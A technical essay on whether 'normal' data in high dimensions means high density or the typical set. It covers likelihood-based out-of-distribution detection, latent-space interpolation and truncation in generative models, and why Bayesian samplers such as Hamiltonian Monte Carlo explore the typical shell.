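With a margin of 78 nats, the typicality rule would accept about 95% of samples from a single Gaussian, but fewer than one in 10⁹⁷ from the mixture. The points it accepts would lie at a distance of about 72 from the centre, in the gap between the shells. To accept 95% of the mixture, the rule would need a margin of 1,129 nats, and it would then accept the whole gap as well.

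| Region | Distance from centre | Share of samples | Density rule | Typicality, margin of 78 nats | Typicality, margin of 1,129 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | almost none | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Narrow shell | about 55 | half | accepts | rejects | accepts 95% |
| Gap | about 72 | almost none | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Wide shell | about 111 | half | accepts 90% | rejects | accepts 95% |

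A single average cannot describe both groups, just as it cannot describe a machine that tosses either a fair coin or a 90% coin. Density of states could describe both groups.

The density rule does better on this mixture, but all its false alarms come from the wide group. If that group made up 4% of normal data instead of half, a density rule with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject every member of it.

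Making the narrow group rarer barely changes its log-density. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) show that a class of images with frequency f, spread evenly over a volume V, has log-density log f − log V. The second term dominates because V grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the two-scale mixture, cutting the narrow group's share from a half to one in a million would lower its log-density by about 13 nats, leaving it more than 2,100 nats above the wide group. Guth and colleagues think this explains why models can score foreign images above normal ones.

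Two separate shells are also hard to learn. Guth and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from a similar mixture in 1,000 dimensions, with standard deviations 1 and 4, and trained a small network to match the gradient of the log-density. The network learned the correct gradient where there were samples. But almost no samples fell between the shells, so the relative log-density it assigned to them depended on its random initialization. Guth and colleagues fixed this by training the network to predict how the density changes as noise is added, because enough noise merges the shells. Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026) got the same result in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* with different amounts of noise on two halves of the coordinates. A model trained on gradients alone can therefore learn accurate gradients near all its data and still give two kinds of normal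 input the wrong relative likelihoods.

Log-densities can also spread continuously. For example, a distribution in 3,072 dimensions can have a uniformly random direction and a distance from the centre drawn from half of a bell curve, scaled so that each coordinate has variance 1, as in a standard Gaussian. Its density falls roughly as 1/r³⁰⁷¹ near the centre, and its samples' log-densities have a standard deviation of about 3,400 nats, compared with 39 for the Gaussian. Only about 2% of samples have log-densities within 78 nats of the average. A quarter of the samples lie within 18 units of the centre, where a standard Gaussian practically never puts one. High dimension alone therefore doesn't produce a shell, and the Gaussian's shell depends on its coordinates being independent.

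### High density where data vary in few directions

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, use intrinsic dimension to explain how a model can give foreign images high density and yet never generate them. Their example is a model in three dimensions made of two Gaussians far apart. The normal one has weight 1 − δ and the foreign one has weight δ, which is tiny. Their standard deviations along the three axes are

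(σ, σ, ε) for the normal Gaussian, and (ε, σ, ε) for the foreign one

with ε much smaller than σ. The normal Gaussian is a thin sheet, with local intrinsic dimension 2, and the foreign one is a thin thread, with dimension 1.

A Gaussian's peak density is inversely proportional to the product of its standard deviations. The foreign peak is therefore about δσ/ε times as high as the normal peak, so it is higher whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the foreign peak is 1,000 times as high, but only one sample in a million comes from it.

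To measure the volume around a peak, Kamkari and colleagues divide its probability mass by its density. The result is proportional to

ε³ (σ/ε)^LID

where LID is the local intrinsic dimension. Each further direction in which the data can vary multiplies the volume by σ/ε. In the numerical example, the thread has a billionth of the sheet's volume, which more than cancels its thousandfold higher density.

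The same formula can account for the enormous ratios found with real images. Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gives images of house numbers about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs. If σ/ε were 100 and the house-number images varied in 500 fewer directions than the photographs, they would occupy 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times less volume, so their total probability would be about a millionth of the photographs'. Both numbers are illustrative, but they show that a modest difference in dimension can outweigh a likelihood ratio this large.

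The explanation also accounts for why the failure occurs only when the foreign images are simpler than the normal data. If foreign images varied in more directions than normal ones, a high density around them would extend over a large volume, and the model would often generate them. Trained models don't, so the density there must be low. Simpler foreign images can have high density but almost no probability mass because they occupy a very small volume.

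Kamkari and colleagues assume, like Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, that no image could come from both sources. But they deny that poor fit explains the high likelihoods of foreign images, because their flow trained on clothing gives its own samples lower likelihoods than it gives digits. That comparison concerns only the model's distribution, not the true one. In their own example, the foreign Gaussian is an error in the model, since by assumption the true source never produces such data. Their account is better read as an explanation of how a probability error of one part in a million can become an enormous error in density. It doesn't explain why the error occurs on real foreign images. For that, they rely on the earlier finding that flows learn local pixel patterns that many kinds of image share.

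### A detector with two thresholds

Kamkari and colleagues turn the explanation into a rule that accepts an input only if its log-likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are both high. The only difference from a density threshold is that this rule also rejects inputs with high likelihood and low dimension.

Most estimators of intrinsic dimension use the arrangement of a point's neighbours, but a foreign image has no neighbours among the normal data. The detector therefore estimates the dimension from the flow, which turns latent codes into images. The flow's Jacobian matrix describes how small changes in the code change the image, and each singular value of this matrix measures how much the flow stretches one direction. The estimated dimension is the number of singular values above a threshold τ, which excludes directions that the flow has squashed almost flat.

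For a diffusion model, the detector makes many slightly noisy copies of the image and computes the gradient of the log-density at each one. These gradients point back towards the surface, so they span the directions perpendicular to it. The dimension of the surface is d minus the number of those directions. No single τ worked for every dataset, so Kamkari and colleagues set it for each one by matching the estimates to those of a neighbour-based method on the training images.

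The table gives AUROC values. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Normal data | Foreign data | Flow, likelihood alone | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion model, likelihood alone | Diffusion model, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Clothing | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
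| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| Digits | Clothing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The detector corrects likelihood's worst failures and still performs well where likelihood already works. Some rival methods perform poorly in those cases. With house numbers as normal and CIFAR-10 as foreign, the same flow scored 0.771 when its likelihoods were corrected with an image compressor, and 0.302 when they were compared with those of a background model trained on corrupted images. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned such methods to the cases where likelihood fails. They also tested the length of the gradient of the log-likelihood, which others use as a measure of local mass. With flows, its scores ranged from 0.080 to 0.722 over eight pairs of datasets.

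However, the way they calculate AUROC inflates the score of a rule with two thresholds. At each false-alarm rate, they use the pair of thresholds that catches the most foreign images, which an engineer without foreign examples could not find. Switching off the dimension threshold leaves the likelihood test, so the combined AUROC can never be lower than that of likelihood alone. Even using random numbers as the second score would raise a lower AUROC to 0.5. The results for digits and house numbers are far above 0.5 and are good evidence for the method, but 0.655 for faces is a small gain.

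Earlier flows trained on CIFAR-10 gave faces lower likelihoods than normal photographs, with an AUROC of about 0.9 for likelihood alone, but this one gives them higher likelihoods. The reason may be that Kamkari and colleagues used a cropped version of the face dataset. If so, cropping can change whether an image's likelihood is above or below those of the normal data.

The detector cannot replace a typicality test. A flow can model a standard Gaussian perfectly by leaving every point unchanged, in which case all the singular values of its Jacobian are 1. The estimated dimension is then the same everywhere, and the rule reduces to a density threshold that accepts the centre. Intrinsic dimension does not help to reject the centre because it detects narrow spikes of density, and the centre of a Gaussian is not one.

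### The spread of log-probabilities in photographs

Measurement can partly answer whether photographs form anything like a shell. Guth and colleagues trained an energy-based model on greyscale 64×64 images from ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, and computed the log-density of all 50,000 test images. They report it in decibels per dimension, where a difference of 10 means the density changes by a factor of 10 for every pixel. With 4,096 pixels, one decibel per dimension is 943 nats.

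The log-densities of the test images spanned 34.4 decibels per dimension, or about 32,000 nats in total, which makes the highest density about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the lowest. The same number of samples from a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian would span roughly 380 nats. Images with small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and densely textured images had the lowest. The log-densities follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve with a longer tail on the high-density side. Based on the fitted curve, their standard deviation is about 3,800 nats, or 85 times that of the log-densities of a Gaussian in the same space.

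Plain images can have a far higher density than textured ones. A collection of only 50,000 images can contain both extremes only if there are vastly more possible textured images than plain ones, by a factor that almost cancels the difference in density.

This spread is very damaging for a typical set. By the fitted curve, a margin of two Gaussian standard deviations, or about 90 nats, would accept only about 2% of the photographs. Accepting 95% would take a margin of about 7,300 nats, and because of the long tail, nearly all the rejected photographs would be plain. *The Signal in the Noise* similarly reports that typicality ranks CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most abnormal. A density threshold that accepts 95% of the photographs would instead reject the 5% with the most texture. Averaging over a batch still helps, but the average would need about 7,200 photographs to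 be as stable as the log-density of one Gaussian sample.

Guth and colleagues regard the Gumbel shape as unexplained. If an image were made of many independent parts, its log-density would be a sum of many terms and would follow a bell curve. They mention one simple distribution that does give a Gumbel curve. It is the same in all directions, and distances from its centre follow an exponential distribution. In d dimensions, its log-density at distance r from the centre is roughly −(d − 1) log r, and the negative logarithm of an exponential variable has exactly a Gumbel distribution. This example is closely related to the one with distances drawn from a bell curve, and neither has a thin shell.

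These figures come from a fitted model, so they may partly reflect its errors. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave almost the same log-density to each image, which rules out chance differences in the training data as the cause of the spread, but not an error that both networks share. The networks differed by about 0.1 decibels per dimension, which is small compared with the spread but still a factor of 10⁴¹ in the density of one image. Guth and colleagues warn that the model may be unreliable for detecting images unlike its training data, because nothing in the training controls its values away from that data.

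The top of the range also depends on treating pixel values as continuous. An image with 256 levels per pixel has a probability of at most 1, so a density that stays constant across each level cannot exceed 24.1 decibels per dimension. A higher density means the model has put a spike narrower than one brightness level around the image. Only about 1% of the images are that dense, by the fitted curve. The exact range of 34.4 therefore deserves little weight, but the broad spread among the other 99% is hard to dismiss. That spread also fits ordinary experience with compression, since a picture of a plain wall makes a much smaller file than a picture of a hedge.

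### No single surface

Guth and colleagues also measured how many directions each image can vary in, using the error of a denoiser. They add noise of variance t to an image x and ask for the best estimate of the original. If x lies on a flat surface with m dimensions, the denoiser can remove the noise perpendicular to the surface, but it cannot tell the noise along the surface from real variation. The squared error that remains is about mt, so they define the effective dimension as

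d_eff(x, t) = (1/t) × the average squared error when denoising x

The apparent dimension depends on the scale as well as the image. A long, thin ribbon looks two-dimensional from up close, one-dimensional from further away, and like a point from a great distance.

Guth and colleagues found that photographs differ widely in effective dimension at the same scale. Over a wide range of noise levels, almost every value from near 0 to near 4,096 occurs. This is evidence against a single surface, on which all photographs would have about the same effective dimension at a given scale. High-density images vary in few directions even at fairly small scales, while textured images vary in almost all directions even at fairly large ones. The results mean little for noise with a variance below about 10⁻⁵, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, because such noise is finer than one brightness level.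 But the mixture of dimensions persists up to a variance of 10⁻², where the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 levels.

This supports part of Kamkari and colleagues' explanation, since high density does go with low dimension. It also shows a weakness of their detector. Ordinary photographs with plain backgrounds also have high density and low dimension, so a threshold strict enough to reject simple foreign images will reject some of these photographs too. Whether that matters depends on how many plain photographs the normal data contains.

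Greyscale photographs in a colour dataset lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface. Their red, green and blue values are equal at every pixel, so a 64×64 image that could vary in 12,288 directions varies in at most 4,096. Zilberstein and colleagues measured the log-densities of 50,000 colour images from ImageNet with a related model and again found a Gumbel curve, but the greyscale images produced a second peak near 38 decibels per dimension. The model had concentrated its density around their surface within a width far smaller than one brightness level.

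The greyscale images are a real counterpart of the narrow group in the two-scale mixture. A typicality test centred on the average log-density would reject them, even though they are part of the normal data, while a density threshold would accept them first. Density of states could accept both peaks, but it would then also accept any foreign image whose log-density fell in either one. Many foreign images would be accepted this way, because the log-densities of normal photographs are spread over thousands of nats.

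## Interpolation and sampling in Gaussian latent spaces

An image generator is a function that turns random vectors into images, and the space of these vectors is its latent space. The generator's designers choose the distribution of the vectors, usually a standard Gaussian, so the vectors form a thin shell, though photographs may not. This makes latent spaces a good place to compare the high-density and typical-set definitions of normal, because the density has an exact formula and anyone can give the generator a vector from the centre and look at the image.

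A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to distinguish real images from generated ones, and trains a generator to produce images that the first network misclassifies as real. Each training step uses freshly drawn vectors as the generator's input. If a vector has 512 values, its length is usually about √512, or 22.6, give or take 0.7. The chance of drawing one shorter than 16 is below 4 × 10⁻²², so a hundred million training vectors would almost certainly include none, and training doesn't directly control what the generator does with vectors that short. Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2019), in *Distribution-Interpolation Trade Off in Generative Models*, call this concentration of lengths the soap bubble phenomenon, after a 2017 blog post by Ferenc Huszár.

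### The midpoint of two random vectors

Researchers often check that a generator has not simply memorized its training images by moving in small steps from one random vector to another and looking at the images along the way. The simplest path is a straight line,

y = (1 − t) x₁ + t x₂

where t runs from 0 to 1. If x₁ and x₂ are independent draws, each coordinate of y has variance (1 − t)² + t², which falls from 1 at the ends to ½ in the middle. The midpoint therefore has an expected squared length of d/2 and a length of about √(d/2).

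For d = 512, the midpoint's length is about 16.0, more than nine standard deviations below the 22.6 of a usual draw. Its log-density is about 128 nats higher than a usual draw's, so the density rule would accept it more readily than almost any real draw, while the typicality rule would reject it.

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, noticed the problem in 100 dimensions, where the length of the latent vector drops from about 10 at the ends of a straight path to about 7 in the middle. The generators White tried produced weak images near the middle of these paths.

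### Spherical interpolation

White's solution was to follow the surface of the sphere. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have length R and the angle between them is θ. Let n be the vector of length R that lies in the same plane, perpendicular to x₁ and on the same side as x₂. Then

x₂ = cos θ · x₁ + sin θ · n

and the point a fraction t of the way along the arc is cos(tθ) · x₁ + sin(tθ) · n. Solving the first equation for n and substituting gives

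slerp(x₁, x₂; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] x₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] x₂

This is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp. White took the formula from Ken Shoemake's 1985 work on animating rotations.

The squared length of this point is R²/sin²θ times

sin²((1 − t)θ) + sin²(tθ) + 2 sin((1 − t)θ) sin(tθ) cos θ

This expression equals sin²θ by the addition formulas for sine and cosine, so the length is R all along the path. Two random vectors in 512 dimensions are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular, so each gets a weight of about 0.71 at the midpoint instead of 0.5, which brings the length back from 16.0 to 22.6.

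The formula fails when the vectors are parallel or exactly opposite, because sin θ is then zero. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026), which uses slerp to train an image generator, has special rules for both cases. These rules almost never apply, even though the vectors have only 16 or 32 values.

White's evidence was example images from GANs and VAEs, without measurements. White also warned that a latent space can have "dead zones" that the generator never learned to use, so a vector that fits the Gaussian may still produce a poor image.

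### Matching the whole distribution

Slerp preserves length, which is only one property of a random vector. Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces*, argue that interpolated points should have exactly the distribution the generator was trained on. If the endpoints are independent Gaussian vectors, a point on the straight line between them is already Gaussian and only its variance is wrong. Dividing the point by √((1 − t)² + t²) corrects the variance.

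Some generators use a uniform distribution on a cube instead, with each coordinate between −1 and 1. The coordinates of midpoints bunch around zero. Agustsson and colleagues find each coordinate's percentile among midpoints and replace the coordinate with the value at that percentile of the uniform distribution. For example, 0.5 is at the 87.5th percentile among midpoints, so it becomes 0.75. This method comes from optimal transport, and no other way of restoring the distribution moves the points less on average.

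The table compares the Inception scores of random samples with those of images made from the average of two or four vectors. The score is higher when an image classifier gives confident labels that vary from image to image.

| Training images | Latent distribution | Random samples | Straight line, 2 vectors | Straight line, 4 vectors | Slerp, 4 vectors | Matched, 4 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
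| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 7.90 | 7.12 | 5.84 | 7.87 | 7.91 |
| Faces | Gaussian | 2.05 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Bedrooms | Uniform | 3.90 | 3.57 | 2.95 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Icons | Uniform | 3.70 | 3.56 | 3.45 | 3.72 | 3.69 |

In the bedroom experiment, the score fell by 24%, even though the density rule and the typicality rule would both accept all the averaged vectors. Every point in the cube has the same density, so every point's log-density equals the average. Checking the average squared coordinate would reveal the problem, since it is 1/3 for a random vector and 1/12 for the average of four. This supports the broader argument for typicality, that a normal input should match many average statistics of real samples, but not the choice of log-likelihood as the statistic.

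Exact matching scored no better than slerp, even though slerp midpoints have a slightly wrong distribution. Their squared lengths vary too little, with a standard deviation of about 10 instead of 14 in 100 dimensions. An error of that size evidently made little difference to the generators' output. Even straight lines worked fairly well with the face generator. They scored lower, but the images looked nearly the same with all three methods.

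Errors can also build up over many steps. Agustsson and colleagues took random walks through latent space, adding half of a new random vector at each step. In a Gaussian space, this doubles the latent vector's length after 12 steps. The bedroom and icon generators eventually produced unrecognizable images, while walks that restored the distribution after each step avoided this problem.

Leśniak and colleagues prove that linear interpolation does not preserve any latent distribution with a finite mean, unless that distribution always produces the same point. Switching to another distribution with a finite mean therefore does not avoid the correction. If the midpoint of two draws has the original distribution, then so does the average of four, eight or any higher power of two. By the law of large numbers these averages approach the mean, so all the probability must already be there.

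The theorem does not apply to the Cauchy distribution, because its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Leśniak and colleagues trained a generator with latent vectors drawn from this distribution. Straight-line interpolation worked, but some of the very long vectors gave failed images.

If x₁ and x₂ are the same vector, the interpolation path should stay still, but the Gaussian matching formula makes the vector 41% longer at the midpoint. The formula's guarantee covers the average behaviour of independent pairs and is of little use for two vectors chosen because they are similar. Slerp handles similar vectors better.

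### The truncation trick

The truncation trick in BigGAN, a 2018 GAN by Andrew Brock, Jeff Donahue and Karen Simonyan, is the strongest counterexample to the evidence so far, which suggests that generators need vectors from the shell. They trained BigGAN on ordinary Gaussian vectors. When generating images, they redrew every value whose magnitude was above a threshold, which moves the vectors toward the mode. Lower thresholds gave cleaner images with less variety.

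The effect on length is large. These figures are for a vector with 512 values:

| Threshold | Share of values redrawn at first | Usual length | Log-density above that of an ordinary draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22.6 | 0 nats |
| 2 | 5% | 19.9 | 58 nats |
| 1 | 32% | 12.2 | 181 nats |
| 0.5 | 62% | 6.4 | 235 nats |

With a threshold of 1, the vectors are shorter than the straight-line midpoints that produced weak images for White. Being far inside the shell therefore can't be enough to ruin an image.

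Defenders of density can cite this case, in which denser inputs give better results. Vectors near the mode are the best choice for producing a picture that is clearly a dog. With a threshold of 1, the typicality rule would reject almost all of these vectors, although nothing is wrong with the pictures they produce.

The typical-set argument does predict the loss of variety. The region near the mode contains almost none of the probability, so images from it cannot represent the full range of the training data. A detector tested on truncated samples would raise unrealistically few false alarms, because the unusual but genuine cases would be missing.

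The third view, that the problem lies in the fitted model, explains why truncation improves quality. A perfect generator would turn nearly every vector in the shell into a convincing image, so truncation could only reduce variety. Truncation improves BigGAN's images because the generator handles common content better than unusual content. With truncation, some of the larger versions of the model produced oversaturated images, so Brock and colleagues added a training penalty that made the generator smoother.

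Experiments with faces also suggest that the result depends on the generator. Leśniak and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which images from near the centre were flawed, and concluded that the flaws might come from stopping training too early. With more training, the generator can produce a sensible "median face" at the centre. But every straight path between opposite vectors passes through the same face, so that face reveals little about what the generator has learned.

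### Starting noise in diffusion models

Diffusion models are much more sensitive to atypical latent vectors. They start from a Gaussian noise vector, which completely determines the image if the denoising steps add no further randomness. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) started Stable Diffusion 2.1 from the mode, where every value is zero. The log-density there is −33,875 nats, about 18,400 nats above that of a typical draw, but the model failed to produce a realistic image.

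A likely reason is that the network is trained on inputs with a known amount of noise at each step. A starting vector near the centre has too little, so the network removes noise that isn't there. The dimension is also much higher than in most GANs. With 36,864 values, the shell's radius is 192, and the midpoint of a straight line between two samples has length about 136, roughly 80 standard deviations too short.

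Bodin and colleagues compared interpolation methods on 1,250 pairs of photographs, each showing two objects of the same kind. They ran the model backwards to find the noise for each photograph, then interpolated between the two noise samples. Accuracy is how often a classifier recognized the right kind of object in the new images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

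| Method | Accuracy | FID | Time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9% | 199 | 0.006 s |
| Slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 | 0.009 s |
| Norm-aware optimization | 62.1% | 46.0 | 30 s |
| Distribution matching | 67.4% | 38.9 | 0.006 s |

Straight lines fail almost completely here, whereas in the GAN experiments they lowered the score for pairs by only 4% to 17%. Norm-aware optimization searches for a path on which every vector has a likely length. It was thousands of times slower than slerp and did slightly worse. The distribution-matching method is the same rescaling that Agustsson and colleagues used for Gaussian vectors, extended to any weighted sum and to other latent distributions. It did slightly better than slerp, and both did far better than straight lines.

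The rescaling works only if the endpoints look like Gaussian noise. Noise recovered from a photograph often doesn't, even when the model can reproduce the photograph from it almost perfectly. Bodin and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the recovered values followed a Gaussian distribution. Excluding endpoints that failed avoided many poor interpolations that a check on reproduction alone would have missed.

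### Paths through high-density regions

Another approach is to let the density choose the path. Rygaard, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models*, look for the curve γ that minimizes

½ ∫ ‖γ′(t)‖² dt + λ ∫ S(γ(t)) dt

The first term favours short, smooth curves. The second favours curves through dense regions, because S is usually the negative log-density. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

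Applying this directly to a Gaussian latent space would make the problem worse. The minimizing curve has the same form as slerp, but with hyperbolic sines in place of sines and √λ in place of θ, so it bends toward the centre. For d = 512 and λ = 4, the midpoint's length would be about 10.4, compared with 16.0 for the straight line.

Rygaard and colleagues avoid this by using the density of the squared length instead of the density of the vector. For a squared length s, the logarithm of that density is, up to a constant,

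(d/2 − 1) log s − s/2

The first term accounts for the volume of the shell, and the second is the Gaussian log-density. Their sum peaks at s = d − 2, very close to the shell where samples usually lie. The method therefore finds "high-density" paths in noise space by measuring probability mass.

With a diffusion model on animal faces, these paths had an FID of 182.7, compared with 184.2 for slerp and 200.6 for straight lines. Straight lines scored best on a related measure, the kernel inception distance, but the differences were smaller than the margins of error. Rygaard and colleagues found no major difference in realism between the methods.

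They also computed paths in data space, following the density that the diffusion model had learned. Images along these paths could be blurry, and the method achieved the best FID, 172.7, only after the group converted the images to noise and back. Seeking high density plausibly causes the blur, since smooth images tend to have higher densities than detailed ones.

The method did better with an energy-based model of animal faces, where its FID was about 150, compared with 180 for the best competing method. The competing methods also used that model's density, so the result is evidence that this method uses density better than they do. It doesn't show that the densest images are the most realistic.

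### Constraints on optimized noise

Interpolation starts with two good vectors. Searching for noise that produces a particular result is harder, because the search can leave the shell in any direction. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) does this with video models that predict what a robot's cameras will record after a given series of actions. It searches for rare but possible failures, such as a robot spilling coffee beans. A second model interprets the video and estimates whether the failure has happened, and the search adjusts the starting noise to make a "yes" more likely.

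To keep the videos plausible, the search also pays a penalty when the noise stops looking Gaussian. The penalty has three parts:

- **Length.** The squared difference between the noise vector's length and √D, where D is its number of values.
- **Independence.** The method shuffles the values, divides them into blocks, and checks that positions within the blocks have variance 1 and no correlation with one another.
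- **Spectrum.** The noise should have equal power at all spatial frequencies, so that it contains no stripes or smooth patches.

Only the length penalty follows from the usual definition of the typical set. Seo and colleagues added the other penalties because noise can have the right length but the wrong structure. Their driving model uses 921,600 values, so the shell has a radius of 960. A search in that many dimensions can go wrong in a very large number of directions.

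The method's first test used a simulated car whose steering randomly reverses 20% of the time. The simulation's true rules were known, so it was possible to calculate which of 5,000 trajectories could end in a crash. With the penalty, the search found most of the possible crashes and raised few false alarms. Without the penalty, the model predicted crashes on many trajectories where none was possible. On real driving scenes, removing the penalty lowered both the quality of the videos and how well they matched the requested event.

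For robot manipulation, the full method raised the share of failures detected from 54% to 94%. Training a robot to avoid actions that failed in these videos raised its success rate from 39% to 71%. Most of that improvement may come from the search, so the comparisons with and without the penalty are better evidence that the Gaussian constraints help.

The constraints keep the noise ordinary, but the model still limits how realistic the video can be. A driving model that had not been trained on collisions rarely produced one, even when the search targeted collisions. Its steered videos matched the target less well than random videos from a version that had been trained on collisions.

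## Why Bayesian computation samples the typical set

Statisticians encounter the Gaussian shell when they average over the unknowns in a Bayesian model. There can be thousands of these unknowns, and a program that samples their possible values almost never lands near the most probable combination. The reasons resemble the case for typicality tests, but they concern averages over many points rather than whether one point is normal.

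### Averages over the posterior

A Bayesian analysis describes an analyst's knowledge of an unknown θ as a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior distribution π(θ) and multiplies it by the likelihood L(θ), the probability of the observed data if θ were the true value. By Bayes' theorem, the distribution after seeing the data, called the posterior, is

p(θ) = L(θ) π(θ) / z

where the constant z makes the total probability 1.

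Predictions are averages over the posterior, with each possible value of θ weighted by its probability. As Carpenter notes in the Stan case study, the probability of an event is also the average of a quantity that equals 1 where the event happens and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose an engineer estimates the wear on 100 pump bearings from their vibration, with independent Gaussian uncertainty about each one. If we express each bearing's true wear as its difference from the estimate, in posterior standard deviations, the posterior is a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian. Its mode is the case in which all 100 estimates are exactly right.

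| Quantity | Value at the mode | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the estimate for one bearing | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the squared errors | 0 | 100 |
| Bearings worn more than 2 units beyond their estimate | 0 | 2.3 |
| Chance that there is at least one such bearing | 0% | 90% |

The mode gives the right average for each bearing but implies that no bearing is badly worn. The squared errors of d bearings add up to d on average, but at the mode they add up to 0 for any d.

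A single sample from the shell would be a poor substitute. Its squared length is about right, but its value for a typical bearing is off by about one unit. An accurate average takes many samples. With 1,000 independent samples, the error is about 0.03 for the average of one bearing and about 0.45 for the average sum of squares.

### How re-expressing a parameter moves the mode

The mode also depends on how the analyst writes the parameter. Suppose the logarithm of a pump's failure rate, in failures per year, has a bell-curve posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst could equally well work with the rate itself or with the average time between failures, which is 1 divided by the rate.

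| Parameter | Most probable value | Failures per year at that value |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the failure rate | 0 | 1.00 |
| Failure rate | 0.37 per year | 0.37 |
| Time between failures | 0.37 years | 2.72 |

The density of the rate λ is the density of log λ divided by λ. Its logarithm, −½(log λ)² − log λ plus a constant, peaks at log λ = −1, or λ = 0.37. The largest of the three modes is more than seven times the smallest, although all three come from the same posterior.

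Whichever parameter the engineer uses, the average failure rate is 1.65 per year and the chance that the rate exceeds 2 is 24%. A change of variable alters densities but not the probability of any event. In *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Betancourt (2017) argues from this fact that a method for computing averages should not depend on details of the parameterization, such as the shape of the density.

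### Approximations built on the mode

Finding the mode takes much less computation than drawing a set of samples, and the mode can be the starting point for a good approximation. The Laplace approximation finds the mode, measures how sharply the log-density curves there, and replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same centre and curvature. For the 100 bearings this Gaussian is the exact posterior, so it gives all the averages in the table correctly, whereas the errors from the mode arise because it is used as the only point.

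With enough data, even the single point may be adequate. In a well-behaved model with a fixed number of unknowns, the posterior narrows and approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate. After about 100 failures, the standard deviation of the log failure rate would be about 0.1, and the three modes would be 0.99, 1 and 1.01 failures per year. Similarly, if each bearing estimate had a standard deviation of 0.01 units, the squared errors would sum to 0.01 on average. The mode would still give 0, but few decisions would depend on the difference.

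*Getting Started with Bayesian Statistics* lists a relative of this method, nested Laplace approximation, as an alternative to Stan's samplers. Carpenter raises two objections to plain Laplace approximation in the comments on a 2024 blog post. The first is that the curvature takes a lot of computation, since a model with 10,000 unknowns needs a table of 100 million numbers. The second is that hierarchical models, which are most of what Carpenter's group fits, have no mode.

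A hierarchical model of 100 pumps treats each pump's failure rate as a draw from a population whose spread, τ, is also unknown. If every rate equals the population mean, halving τ multiplies the rates' joint density by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, whatever the data. Unless the prior strongly discourages small values of τ, an optimizer will drive τ to zero, giving an estimate in which all the pumps are identical. The density grows without limit as τ approaches zero, but that region holds hardly any probability, because the volume in which all 100 rates stay within τ of the mean shrinks by the same factor of 2¹⁰⁰ each time τ halves.

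### How a sampler moves along the shell

Betancourt also explains the shell as the region where density times volume is largest. Splitting each axis into three intervals, with the mode in the middle one, gives three boxes in one dimension, nine in two, and 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, in 100. Only one of these boxes contains the mode, so almost all the volume lies away from it. Only the shell contributes much to an average, and Betancourt calls it the typical set. Searching for it with a regular grid would be impractical, since ten values per unknown make 10¹⁰⁰ points in 100 dimensions.

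Markov chain Monte Carlo reaches this region by moving randomly from point to point, under rules that make the chain visit each region in proportion to its probability. The simplest version, random-walk Metropolis, proposes a new point by adding Gaussian noise to the current one. It accepts the new point if the density there is higher, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old.

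In 100 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate lowers the log-density by about 50 nats on average. The sampler would accept a drop of that size with probability 2 × 10⁻²². Reducing the noise to 0.24 cuts the average drop to about 3 nats, and the sampler accepts nearly a quarter of its proposals. But each move covers only about 2.4 units, while two independent samples are usually about 14 units apart, so the chain needs a few hundred proposals to give as much information as one independent sample.

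The gradient of the log-density would give the sampler a direction, but following it leads to the mode. Betancourt compares this to a satellite at rest, which falls straight onto the planet. A satellite with enough sideways momentum stays in orbit, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the sampler momentum in the same way. It draws a random momentum vector v, usually from a Gaussian, and follows the equations of motion

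dθ/dt = v and dv/dt = ∇ log p(θ)

These keep the total energy, −log p(θ) + ½‖v‖², constant. For a standard Gaussian the gradient is −θ, and the solution is

θ(t) = θ₀ cos t + v₀ sin t

In high dimensions, θ₀ and v₀ both have length close to √d and are nearly perpendicular, so θ(t) stays at a distance of about √d from the centre. The path is almost the same arc that spherical interpolation follows between two latent vectors. After a quarter turn, θ equals v₀, which is a sample independent of θ₀. One trajectory therefore replaces several hundred random steps, although it requires several gradient calculations.

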